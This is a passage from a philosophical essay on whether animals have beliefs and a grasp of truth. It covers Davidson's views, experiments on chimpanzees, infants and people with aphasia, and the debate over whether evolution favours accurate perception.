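Couto thinks most readers have misunderstood Davidson. In Couto's reading, Davidson never meant to deny that animals think, only to argue that we can never confirm that they do. Ascribing beliefs to a dog can help us predict what it will do, but the same is true of a missile. Several of Davidson's remarks support this reading. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he wrote that some of his considerations suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". When he discussed a tribe of monkeys with a danger call, he said he was not arguing that they had no beliefs.

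The reading fits the arguments about oak trees and background beliefs, which concern what could justify ascribing one belief instead of another, but not the main argument, whose premises are about what it takes to *have* a belief. Notes from the Wired, a blog that summarises "Rational Animals", quotes Davidson as holding that "in order to think, one must have the concept of a thought". If that were true, and the concept required language, the dog would have no beliefs for us to confirm. Starzak and Newen accordingly take Davidson to argue that animals have no beliefs, and Stich to argue only that we can't justify ascribing any to them.

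Davidson, as Couto reads him, also faces a problem that Couto acknowledges. Davidson held that all interpretation, even of speech, leaves some choice between equally good accounts. If this is a reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, it is also a reason to doubt that people do. Couto replies that speech introduces norms that let us treat someone as acting for reasons, but admits that this may not remove the difficulty. Davidson also seems willing to interpret people from their silent behaviour and, as Roskies says, would not refuse to ascribe beliefs to a person merely because they said nothing.

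Hans-Johann Glock takes a position between Davidson's and the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree. Glock is unconvinced that belief requires the concept of belief, but thinks the points about fine distinctions and background beliefs help show which thoughts depend on language. In Glock's view, animals can have simple thoughts, but we describe even these awkwardly, because "cat" and "tree" are connected to other ideas that mean nothing to a dog. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's well-known example of the limits of thought without language, we can say that a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it tomorrow, because nothing a dog can do would show that it was thinking of tomorrow in particular.

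This more modest view is the most plausible conclusion to draw from Davidson's arguments. They give good reason to doubt that the dog thinks of the tree as an oak, and some reason to doubt that it understands what a mistake is, but they don't show that it can't be mistaken about where the cat is. Whether it has a belief about this depends on details missing from Malcolm's story. A dog that always barks at the last tree a cat ran towards, and can do nothing else with the information, may be closer to the plover than to a person. If it would also wait behind the oak to cut off the cat's escape, and leave for the maple when it heard a yowl there, the case for a false belief is much stronger.

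## Chimpanzees, infants and people with aphasia: inference and correction without language

The dog at the tree would be a better example of an animal with beliefs if it changed its mind in response to good evidence but not poor evidence. Chimpanzees can do something like this. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published five experiments in *Science* in which a chimpanzee chose a box that might contain food, received another clue and chose again. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part in each experiment, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

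In the first two experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes. They gave the chimpanzee a clue pointing to one box and let it choose, then gave it a clue pointing to the other and let it choose again. Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* explains that showing the food was a strong clue, while shaking the box to make something rattle inside was a weak one. The researchers varied which clue came first, and the 15 chimpanzees switched more often when the weaker one did. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, reports that in each experiment a difference this large would have had less than one chance in a thousand of occurring if the order didn't matter. A chimpanzee that simply followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in both orders, and one that stuck to its first choice would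 never have switched. Briefly's *The evolution of rationality* reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and quotes Engelmann as saying that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

A fixed rule, such as trusting one's eyes over one's ears, could still produce this result. The third experiment tested whether the chimpanzees ignored the weaker clue, using one box with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one that they could see was empty. When the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they had kept track of it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers either repeated a clue, for instance by shaking the same box again, or gave a new one, such as dropping a second piece of food into a box. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often after new clues, so they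 were not just counting clues, although the extra food itself might have attracted them.

### The stone in the box

The fifth experiment relied on the distinction between overriding and undermining defeaters, which Melis and Blakey (2025) explain with two examples in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*. An *overriding* defeater shows that a belief is false, as when someone who remembers having tomatoes looks in the pantry and finds none. An *undermining* defeater shows only that the evidence for a belief was bad. Suppose a stranger tells you the way to the post office, and a traffic warden then tells you the stranger is a pathological liar. You no longer have a reason to think the post office is where the stranger said, but you haven't learned that it is somewhere else.

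In one version of the experiment, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the other version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone or the picture, and the effect was similar for sounds and sights. The leaf was a good control, because it makes it less likely that chimpanzees simply lose interest in a box when something other than the expected food comes out of it. (It isn't a perfect control, since chimpanzees do eat some leaves.)

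In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says that it is very hard to explain this behaviour without "some notion of reflection". But a chimpanzee could get the right answer by thinking only about food, stones and noises. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box, there is a stone in the first box one time in five, and that box rattles if it contains food, a stone or both. The chance that it contains food, given that it rattles, is

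0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

Once the experimenter shows that there was a stone, the rattle is no longer evidence of food, and the chance goes back to 50 per cent. Even a weak clue in favour of the other box then makes switching the better choice. If the experimenter shows a leaf instead, the chance stays at 83 per cent, because leaves don't rattle. None of this requires the chimpanzee to think about its evidence or its beliefs.

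Learning that a source is unreliable may require more than correcting a single belief. Melis and Blakey imagine a new colleague, Sam, who says he will come to meetings and send documents but doesn't. Each broken promise overrides one belief, and after several you stop relying on what Sam says. Melis and Blakey think young children might learn to do this before they can think about thoughts. Such a child would have a partial grasp of the concept of evidence. The child could treat what Sam says as misleading without understanding that evidence is evidence for a belief. This ability would fall between that of a dog that merely corrects itself and that of a thinker who has the concept of belief, as Davidson required.

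So far, the evidence for this stage in creatures with little or no language is not encouraging. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes an experiment by Blakey and colleagues with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated which of two screens hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both then used a new gesture. A participant that had concluded the second person was unreliable should have been less willing to follow that person's new gesture. According to the full title of *Nonverbal Rationality?*, the children, dogs and pigs all responded unselectively.

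Another experiment from Schleihauf and Engelmann's line of research bears on Davidson's idea that we learn about error by disagreeing with others. A chimpanzee chose a box, and then a competitor chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had received evidence, though not always what the evidence was. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that the 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .043). It suggests that disagreement can lead a chimpanzee to reconsider without language, but the chimpanzee might simply have learned that an animal that has looked inside a box tends to choose the one with food.

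### Why two cups are not enough

True and false contents can also combine to yield new ones. If the food is in cup A or cup B, and it isn't in A, then it must be in B. Logicians call this inference a *disjunctive syllogism*, and psychologists often call it inference by exclusion. It is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion (Cognition and Culture, *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*). To make such inferences, an animal would seem to need some way to represent "or" and "not", and maps do not obviously have one.

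In 2004 Josep Call hid food under one of two cups and showed apes that one cup was empty, or shook it so that they could hear that it was. They then chose the other cup. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) lists monkeys, crows, parrots, dogs and toddlers among those that have since passed this kind of test. But a subject can pass just by avoiding the empty cup and taking the other. Suppose an ape initially gives cups A and B each a 50 per cent chance of containing the food. When it learns that A is empty, it could leave B at 50 per cent and still choose B, because 50 per cent is better than nothing. It would not have inferred that the food is certainly in B.

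Call later tested this explanation with a third cup. He hid food under one of two cups behind a barrier, while the third cup stood untouched on the table. He then showed the ape what was under one of the first two cups, removed that cup and let the ape choose between the remaining two. The apes preferred the removed cup's partner if the removed cup had been empty, but had no preference if it had contained the food. They chose between the same two cups in both cases, so what they saw under the removed cup must have affected how they regarded its partner.

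### Four cups and a guess

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey made the test harder in 2016. They hid one sticker under cup A or B and another under cup C or D, then showed a child that A was empty. The child should choose B, which certainly has a sticker, while C and D each have only a 50 per cent chance of having one. A child who merely avoided A would choose B a third of the time. Three-year-olds chose B more often than chance, but younger children did not. Gautam and colleagues later added trials in which the first cup contained a sticker, which was then no longer available. Since each pair had only one sticker, the child should then choose C or D. Children didn't reliably do this until they were five.

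Brian Leahy and Carey proposed in 2020 that young children and animals have only a *minimal model* of possibility. Faced with two cups, they imagine the sticker under one and treat this guess as a fact until something contradicts it, rather than keeping both possibilities in mind. In the four-cup task, a child might guess A and C. When A turns out to be empty, the child moves the first guess to B, so B and C both seem certain. The child therefore chooses B half the time, and would do the same after guessing B to begin with.

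| What the subject does | A is empty: chooses B | A had the item: chooses C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids A and chooses at random | 33% | 67% |
| Guesses one cup in each pair and corrects wrong guesses | 50% | 100% |
| Reasons that there is an item in A or B, and perhaps in both | 100% | 67% |
| Reasons that there is an item in A or B, but not in both | 100% | 100% |

(The 100 per cent in the second row assumes that the guesser remembers there was only one item in each pair.)

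Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon tried the task on baboons in 2021, and let them open the first cup themselves to make the task more like looking for food. Only four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. When the first cup was empty, these four as a group chose its partner more often than chance. Three did so individually, but only two clearly beat the 50 per cent that a guesser would achieve. When the first cup had food, the three successful baboons switched pairs no more often than chance, so they fit the third row best. However, two animals are too few to conclude much about baboons in general.

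Chimpanzees' choices were closer to the second row. Engelmann and colleagues found that the chimpanzees chose B 48 per cent of the time when A was empty, and switched to the other pair 85 per cent of the time when A had food. In a three-cup version, one cup certainly had food and one of the other two held a second piece. The chimpanzees chose the certain cup only 51 per cent of the time, which also looks like guessing.

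Jones and Call gave the task to 19 apes of four species, in both Mody and Carey's version and the baboon version. When an experimenter opened the first cup, the apes stayed with the same pair on 40 per cent of trials if the cup was empty and switched on 69 per cent if it had food. This was only slightly better than choosing at random, and the chimpanzees did not adjust their choices to what was in the first cup. But a five-year-old orangutan did very well when she opened the first cup herself, switching pairs 8 per cent of the time after finding nothing and about 90 per cent of the time after finding food. She did well from the first session, so she didn't seem to be learning a rule over the course of the trials.

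The orangutan might still have been using a rule, such as "If you find food, try the other pair, and if you don't, stay". To test this, Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair, which reverses the right response. They gave a mixture of these reversed trials and ordinary ones to nine apes that had done well and six new chimpanzees. On the ordinary trials, whether the apes switched no longer depended significantly on what they found first. On the reversed trials, the orangutan made some of the mistakes the rule would produce. Jones and Call conclude that the apes failed to apply the inference flexibly, but suspect that the task demands too much memory and attention for a small reward. Both groups had passed a simpler test of the same inference.

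### Half a grape

Jones and Call (2024) describe the simpler test in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which had a grape under it. Before the chimpanzee could look, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape, which the chimpanzee could take instead of its chosen cup. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape 11 per cent of the time if they had seen where the whole grape went, and 53 per cent if a screen had hidden it. An even chance of a whole grape is worth half a grape, so a chimpanzee that was sensitive to the odds would be expected to take the half roughly half the time. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as a fact would have had no more reason to take the half grape after guessing than after seeing where the whole grape went.

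Perhaps seeing the grape just leaves a stronger memory than guessing. In a second experiment, the screen always hid the grape, but sometimes there was only one cup behind it. The chimpanzees took the half grape about a tenth of the time with one cup and 37 per cent of the time with two. This is hard to reconcile with the minimal model. It also tells against a suggestion by Engelmann and colleagues that a chimpanzee marks each piece of food as being in some region, which may cover one cup or two, and then chooses between regions without regard to their size. (That would be a way for something like a map to represent "A or B".)

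In the last experiment, the chimpanzee saw what was under the cup it had *not* chosen. It then either kept its own cup, which it still hadn't looked under, or took the half grape. The chimpanzees took the half grape 13 per cent of the time when the other cup had been empty and 71 per cent when it had contained the whole grape. Avoiding the empty cup can't explain the difference, because the other cup was gone in both cases. The result was less clear in an earlier version, in which the experimenter put the half grape where the rejected cup had been. Even in the later version, when the chimpanzees' own cup had to be empty, they kept it 29 per cent of the time.

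Jones and Call point out that the chimpanzees may not have been making a deduction. When the other cup is empty, a chimpanzee might raise its estimate of the chance that its own cup has the grape from 50 per cent to nearly 100, without treating the conclusion as necessary. The four-cup task has the same problem. This distinction may not matter much for the question of truth, though. A state that represents a cup as likely to have a grape can match the world well or badly, and in this experiment information about one cup changes a state about another as the facts require.

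José Luis Bermúdez thinks that real logical inference is impossible without language. According to Nelson's *The Nonlinguistic Mind* (2024), Bermúdez argues that to grasp "or" or "not", one must be able to think about how the truth or falsity of a whole thought depends on its parts, and that only language makes such thinking about thoughts possible. Nelson objects that this relies on a formal view of inference that doesn't fit research on how ordinary adults reason. The objection seems fair, since people ruled out possibilities long before truth tables were invented. But Bermúdez could still make the weaker claim that a chimpanzee might manage with pairs of opposites such as "full" and "empty", without having a "not" that it could apply to any thought.

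### Infants and the hidden flower

Human infants are a useful comparison because they will eventually have language but don't have it yet. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed 12- and 19-month-olds animations of two objects whose tops looked the same, such as a dinosaur and a flower. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. The screen then revealed the dinosaur, so the object in the cup had to be the flower. Infants looked longer if the cup turned out to contain another dinosaur. Their eye movements and pupils also changed when they could first have worked out what was in the cup, before they saw the result.

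A later paper, *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, reports that infants identified a hidden object by elimination, then used that conclusion to judge whether a person's action fitted that person's preferences and, in a fourth experiment, to learn what someone preferred. This makes it less likely that they were just responding to an odd-looking scene. Leahy and Carey's alternative still applies in part, since an infant might have guessed which object was in the cup and corrected the guess when the dinosaur appeared, though that would also be a kind of correction without language. But if one-year-olds can reason by exclusion, something else must explain why the two-year-olds in Mody and Carey's study found four cups so difficult. Memory for small numbers of things is not an obvious explanation, because infants are quite good at it.

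### Where someone else thinks it is

We can show that a creature understands error by showing that it expects others to act on false beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans videos while recording their eye movements. In one, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves the scene. The man comes back and walks towards the haystacks with a stick. Of the 22 apes that looked at either haystack before he reached them, 17 looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure hide. In a second experiment, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 20 of 30 did the equivalent, which is not quite statistically significant by itself.

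The figure had gone, so the apes couldn't have been looking for it. But they might have learned that people go back to where they last saw something, which is a rule about behaviour rather than belief. In 2019 Kano and colleagues addressed this by giving each ape experience of one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was see-through up close. The apes then watched a video in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone else moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to expect the person to search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same video, so a rule about what people do behind barriers doesn't explain the difference.

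The evidence that infants can track false beliefs has become weaker. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone with a false belief about a toy's location searched in the right place. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance to where a mistaken person would search. Researchers in several laboratories have since had trouble repeating such results. In 2021 a team that included some of the original researchers repeated the 2007 experiment in two laboratories and did not find the effect. This doesn't show that infants lack the ability, because eye movements may be a poor measure of it. But it is a reason to be cautious about the ape results, which depend on the same kind of measure.

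Even if the ape results hold up, apes might not need to understand belief to produce them. An ape might remember where a person last encountered an object and expect the person to go there. It could then predict the man's mistake without representing that he believes something false.

### Adults who lost their grammar

Some adults lose the ability to use sentences after a stroke or other brain damage, a form of *aphasia*. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, S.A., who had kept many single words but could barely understand or produce sentences. He still passed tests of causal reasoning and tests of what someone with a false belief would think. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported that three men with severe grammatical impairments could still do arithmetic. The men had difficulty with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The man chased the lion" and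 "The lion chased the man", but they understood that reversing a subtraction changes the answer, and could work out sums with brackets.

In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this and later evidence in *Nature* and argued that language is mainly a tool for communication, not for thought. People with severe aphasia can often still solve logical problems, do sums and reason about what others think. Brain imaging also supports their view, because the areas that respond strongly when healthy people read or listen to sentences respond little when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or think about other people's minds.

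So an adult can work out that someone is mistaken without running through sentences, but it doesn't follow that someone who had never had language could learn to do this. S.A. had spoken normally for decades before his illness, and he may have used language to acquire concepts that he could then use without it. He also still had words, and other people continued to treat him as someone with reasons for what he said. Davidson could therefore accept all of Varley and Siegal's results.

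People who grew up with less language provide a better test. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of a new sign language with few signs for mental states. They did worse on tests of false belief than younger signers whose language had more of these signs, and improved after learning some of them. This suggests that language helps people to understand false belief, at least well enough to pass such tests. But these adults had lived and worked with others for years, and had almost certainly held false beliefs of their own before they learned a sign for "think".

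### Noticing a mistake and knowing what a mistake is

A creature that notices a mismatch and changes course has detected an error, but it has the concept of truth only if it also understands that its earlier state was false. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, suggest a way to tell the two apart. Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to the calls of an animal that has often raised false alarms, but they may treat these calls merely as uninformative. Suppose a coin is in either the red box or the white box, and someone hears that it is in the white one. If they treat this claim as false, they can infer that the coin is in the red box, but if they treat it only as uninformative, they still don't know which box it is in.

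Mascaro and Morin tried this on 13 two-year-olds. When the experimenter said that one of the boxes did not contain the coin, 11 of the children chose the other. But when a puppet said which box the coin was in and the experimenter added that this was not true, 10 of them chose the puppet's box anyway. Three-year-olds could use such comments correctly, and four-year-olds could also understand "It is not true that it is not true". Mascaro and Morin think that younger children's trust in what they are told may hide some of their understanding, though the two-year-olds may not have known the word "true".

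The chimpanzees' behaviour is closer to treating evidence as uninformative than to treating it as false. When the stone comes out of the box, the rattle stops being a reason to expect food there, but it doesn't become a reason to expect food somewhere else. Jones and Call's title says that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong. But a chimpanzee that thought only that the cup might be empty, and had no thought about its own guess, would take the half grape just as often. Krupenye, commenting in Scientific American on Schleihauf and colleagues' study, agrees with Engelmann that the chimpanzees reflect in some way, but is agnostic about what their reflection contains, since they might think mainly in pictures.

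The experiments therefore give good evidence that chimpanzees can detect and correct errors, and some evidence that they keep more than one possibility in mind. Both abilities make it more reasonable to call their states true or false, because information about one box affects what they do about another, and they abandon a choice when they lose their reason for it. The experiments don't show that chimpanzees have the concept of truth. Better evidence of that would be a chimpanzee that treated its own mistake differently from a change in the world, like the dog imagined earlier. After finding a box empty, it would rely less on the clue that led it there if the food had never been in the box, but not if someone had moved the food since the clue appeared.

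## Simulated perceivers: when accuracy pays

Most of the animals discussed so far get what they want fairly often, and it is natural to suppose that this is because their inner states are mostly accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash disagree. They argue that natural selection rewards an animal for perceiving what is good for it, and that an animal that perceives how things really are will usually lose out. They support this with simulated contests and a theorem. (Success semantics links truth to success by definition, but Hoffman and Prakash define accuracy without mentioning success.)

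### Seeing how good, not how much

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in one folder may be stored in different places on the disk, and the folder is useful because it hides this. One of his examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle, which is shiny and brown like a female.

In this debate, a perception is *veridical* if it preserves some structure that the world has. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) give the example of a creature that sees light grey where there is a lot of food and dark grey where there is little. Its percepts preserve the order from less to more, and grey need not resemble food for them to do so. If the creature instead saw light grey for a medium amount and dark grey for both a small and a large amount, its percepts would not preserve this order. In *Varieties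 of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, Edelman (2014) accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about relations and that evolution should favour this.

Now suppose an animal eats plants that grow in patches, and each patch holds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of some mineral. Too little or too much is harmful, so the payoffs for the four amounts are 1, 3, 3 and 1. The animal sees every patch as either red or green. It always has one patch of each colour to choose from, and it picks the colour with the higher average payoff. If it sees patches with 2 or 3 units as green and those with 1 or 4 as red, it chooses green and gets a payoff of 3 every time. If its perception is veridical and sorts patches by amount, with 1 and 2 red and 3 and 4 green, each colour has an average payoff of 2, so the animal averages only 2.

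Many payoffs rise and then fall. People can live only where oxygen is between 19.5 and 23.5 per cent of the air, according to *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. The paper also proves that the proportion of possible payoff functions that preserve order approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow. With four amounts and four possible payoffs, for example, only 35 of the 256 possible functions never go down as the amount goes up. With ten of each, the proportion is less than one in 100,000. But this count includes payoffs that jump up and down at random, whereas similar amounts of food usually have similar effects. So the probability that a payoff preserves order in practice isn't close to zero.

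### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The theorem concerns a different contest, in which the competitors have the same percepts but use them differently. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies. A perceiver using the "truth" strategy assumes that each percept came from the state of the world that most probably caused it, and chooses the percept whose state has the highest payoff. A perceiver using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that might have caused each percept, weighted by their probability given that percept, and chooses the percept with the highest average. Both perceivers know how common each state is, how often it causes each percept and what its payoff is.

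Their example has three foods and two percepts, which we can call a sweet smell and a sour smell. The probabilities are as follows.

| Food | Payoff | Probability if it smells sweet | Probability if it smells sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The truth strategy takes the sweet food to be B and the sour food to be C, and chooses the sweet one because 4 is more than 3. Its average payoff is

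(1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5.

The fitness-only strategy chooses the sour food, whose average payoff is

(1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6.

According to the theorem, with *n* percepts and randomly chosen payoffs and prior probabilities of the states, the fitness-only strategy has at least an (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) chance of strictly dominating. This is 50 per cent for 5 percepts and 90 per cent for 21. The proof derives this figure by counting the ways to pair the percept ranked highest under one strategy with the percept ranked highest under the other, as if the two were unrelated. But they usually are related, because the most probable state also has the most weight in the average payoff. If each percept can come from only one state, the strategies always agree, however many percepts there are.

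A more serious problem is that the losing strategy isn't a good example of an accurate perceiver. It treats its best guess as certain and ignores the one chance in five that the sour food is A. The winning strategy relies on accurate information about how common A is and how often it smells sour. So the example shows that acting on the odds is better than acting on a best guess, which someone who cares about truth can accept. Prakash and colleagues say that they gave both strategies probabilities of world states only to let them compete on equal terms. In their own view, perceptual inference takes place among an animal's representations, not among states of the objective world, so neither strategy in the theorem matches their own account of perception.

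### One set of percepts for several goals

The patches example doesn't have this problem, since its veridical perceiver makes the best use of what it sees. But the example includes only one goal. Suppose the animal sometimes has parasites, and only a large dose of the mineral gets rid of them. When it has parasites, the payoffs are 0, 0, 4 and 4. The animal knows which goal it has, but the patches look the same to it whether it is hungry or ill.

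| How it sorts the patches | Feeding | Treating parasites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By payoff for feeding: {2, 3} and {1, 4} | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| By amount: {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the two goals are equally common, sorting by amount now does best, though this depends partly on which patches are available. Suppose an animal sees only the 3-unit patches as green, so that its percepts do not preserve the order of the amounts. Because 3 units is a good amount for both goals, the animal would average 3.5 if there were always a green patch to choose. But if it has to choose between two different amounts picked at random, and guesses when they look the same, it averages only 2.5. Sorting by amount then averages about 2.67, more than any other way of dividing the four amounts between two colours.

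In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of perceivers like these. Each of 1,000 agents saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. In each generation, an agent made 100 choices among 2 to 11 options. It worked out which colour was better for its current goal and took something of that colour. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their parent's colours with occasional mutations. Perceivers counted as veridical if a single boundary separated their reds from their greens. Only about 1 per cent of the agents met this standard at the start. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals.

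| Number of possible goals | Runs in which the most common perceiver was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

An animal may not need hundreds of goals for veridical perception to win, because many of these randomly chosen goals had similar payoffs. In a second set of simulations with two goals, veridical perceivers won every run when the payoffs overlapped by about 10 per cent, 91 per cent of runs when they overlapped by about half, and about a tenth of runs when the two goals were nearly identical.

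These results depend on the assumption that an animal's goals don't change how things look to it. If patches looked different to an animal when it was hungry than when it was sick, it could have a separate set of misleading percepts for each goal. In support of the assumption, Berke and colleagues point out that people still see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal after measuring them, but accept that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception. They also say that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could reserve one for each task, and that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung.

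They conclude that people probably "perceive the world as it is, after all". That conclusion is broader than the simulations support, because the winning perceivers could only tell a lot of something from a little.

Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its version of Hoffman's model, a perceiver detects a cue between 0 and 1, such as the colour of a banana, and reduces it to one of four signals. When the best value is in the middle, the best order-preserving perceiver scores 0.48 and the best perceiver of Hoffman's kind scores 0.67. The paper then considers bark beetles, which choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, the best smell is weak if the bark is dark and strong if it is light. A perceiver that preserves the order of smells, and leaves a later stage to combine them with bark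 colour, scores 0.66. A perceiver whose signals already reflect the value of each smell scores at most 0.44.

This comparison is a little unfair, because only the order-preserving perceiver changes its response to a signal when the bark changes. Berke and colleagues gave all their agents that ability, and the order-preserving ones still did best. Martínez also explains well why order should matter. The beetle can't learn much about how good a tree is from smell or bark alone, so the part of its brain that processes smell can't determine the tree's quality and does best to pass on how strong the smell is.

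Dalla Riva proves a more general result in *Between Interface and Truth*. If an animal uses one fixed set of percepts for all its tasks, and has enough of them, the best percepts distinguish two states exactly when the difference between them matters to some task. A new task can therefore add to the distinctions the animal needs but never remove any. In the example, feeding requires the animal to distinguish {2, 3} from {1, 4}, and treating parasites requires it to distinguish {1, 2} from {3, 4}, so an animal that does both must distinguish all four amounts.

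Dalla Riva's result holds even if the percepts have no order. An animal could see the four amounts as blue, red, yellow and green, and do equally well if it had learned what each colour was good for. Order becomes more useful when the animal has to correct something. For example, an animal that perceives only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to look for more salt or less.

Whether perceiving the truth makes an animal fitter depends on how many different things the animal uses its percepts for. So *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later statement of Hoffman's view, goes too far when it claims that the mathematics of evolution flatly contradicts the idea that perceiving the truth increases fitness.

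### Bacteria that learn only what they need

Animals also learn, and what they learn depends on where their goals take them. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) simulates bacteria that look for the source of a chemical. A bacterium can sense only whether it is facing towards higher or lower concentrations. It can "run" forward or "tumble" to face in a random direction, and it has to learn how likely each action is to leave it facing towards higher concentrations. Its world model has four parts, one for each action in each of the two situations.

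The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: pursuing the goal, seeking information, doing both, and acting at random. They trained 300 models for each combination of method and training length. To test a model, they put a bacterium 400 units from the source and let it move for 1,000 steps. All the bacteria chose actions the same way during the test, so any differences came from what they had learned.

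| How it acted while learning | Accuracy of its model | Performance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sought information | Among the highest | Good, after longer training |
| Acted at random | Among the highest | Good, after longer training |
| Did both (goal and information) | Clearly lower | Best, after the least training |
| Pursued only the goal | Lowest | Hardly better than with no training |

The simulated bacteria that performed best did not have the most accurate models. They learned more than any others about running when they were already facing the right way, which is mostly what they had to do to reach the source, and less about the other three parts of the model. When the researchers reversed the bacteria's preferences, the bacteria learned most about running the other way. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a model can support successful behaviour partly *because* it departs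 from the truth. That wording is misleading, since the bacteria did well because they had used their limited experience to learn what mattered, and believing something false about tumbling did not help them.

The simulated bacteria that pursued only their goal had the least accurate models and gained almost nothing from training. A bad early model led them to act in ways that never produced the evidence needed to correct it. A model can be wrong about many things and still work, but pursuing a goal doesn't guarantee that a learner will get even the parts relevant to that goal right.

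### False alarms and false beliefs

The best-known argument for useful error has to do with costs. Suppose that a rabbit hears a rustle, that a predator causes 5 per cent of rustles, and that running away always works. Running costs the rabbit 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator costs the equivalent of 100. Over 1,000 rustles, a rabbit that always runs loses 1,000 units. A rabbit that runs only when a predator is more likely than not never runs, and loses 50 × 100 = 5,000. In general it is worth running whenever

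(chance of a predator) × 100 > 1,

that is, whenever the chance is more than 1 per cent. The rabbit that always runs is right to do so, although 95 per cent of its flights are unnecessary.

This doesn't show that the rabbit has a useful false belief. It may take every rustle to be a predator, in which case it is usually wrong. Or it may represent a 5 per cent chance of a predator and have a policy of running whenever the chance is above 1 per cent. Then its representation is accurate and only its policy is cautious. The rabbit would run at every rustle in either case, so we can't tell which is true by watching it in these conditions.

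We could tell a rabbit that represents the odds from one that is certain there is a predator by changing the losses. Suppose the rabbit is starving and has found food, so running away would now lose it 10 units. The expected loss from staying is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the rabbit that represents the odds stays and eats. The rabbit that is certain there is a predator expects to lose 100 by staying, so it runs. Its false belief did no harm under the original losses, but now it loses an extra 5 units per rustle on average. A third rabbit might run from rustles by simple reflex. It would run in both situations, so running when hungry wouldn't prove that a rabbit had a false belief.

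A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes a subtler example that Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1993. An animal's perceptual system registers a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and the animal survives more often because it flees sooner. But if this inner state always occurs when the predator is at 30 feet, and only ever makes the animal flee, it could just as well represent 30 feet in an animal that flees early. We would have better reason to say that it represents 20 feet if the same kind of state also guided the animal's leaps across 20-foot streams. The error would then be real, but it might also harm the animal, for instance by making it give up on a burrow that it had time to reach.

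An error can be useful in one task without doing harm elsewhere. The same comment mentions work by Adrienne Prettyman on systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision that make it easier to tell things apart. Someone who needs to know which of two lines is longer may do better if the difference looks larger than it is. This error preserves the order of the lengths, so the perception would still count as veridical by Hoffman and Prakash's definition.

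### Can accuracy be a biological function?

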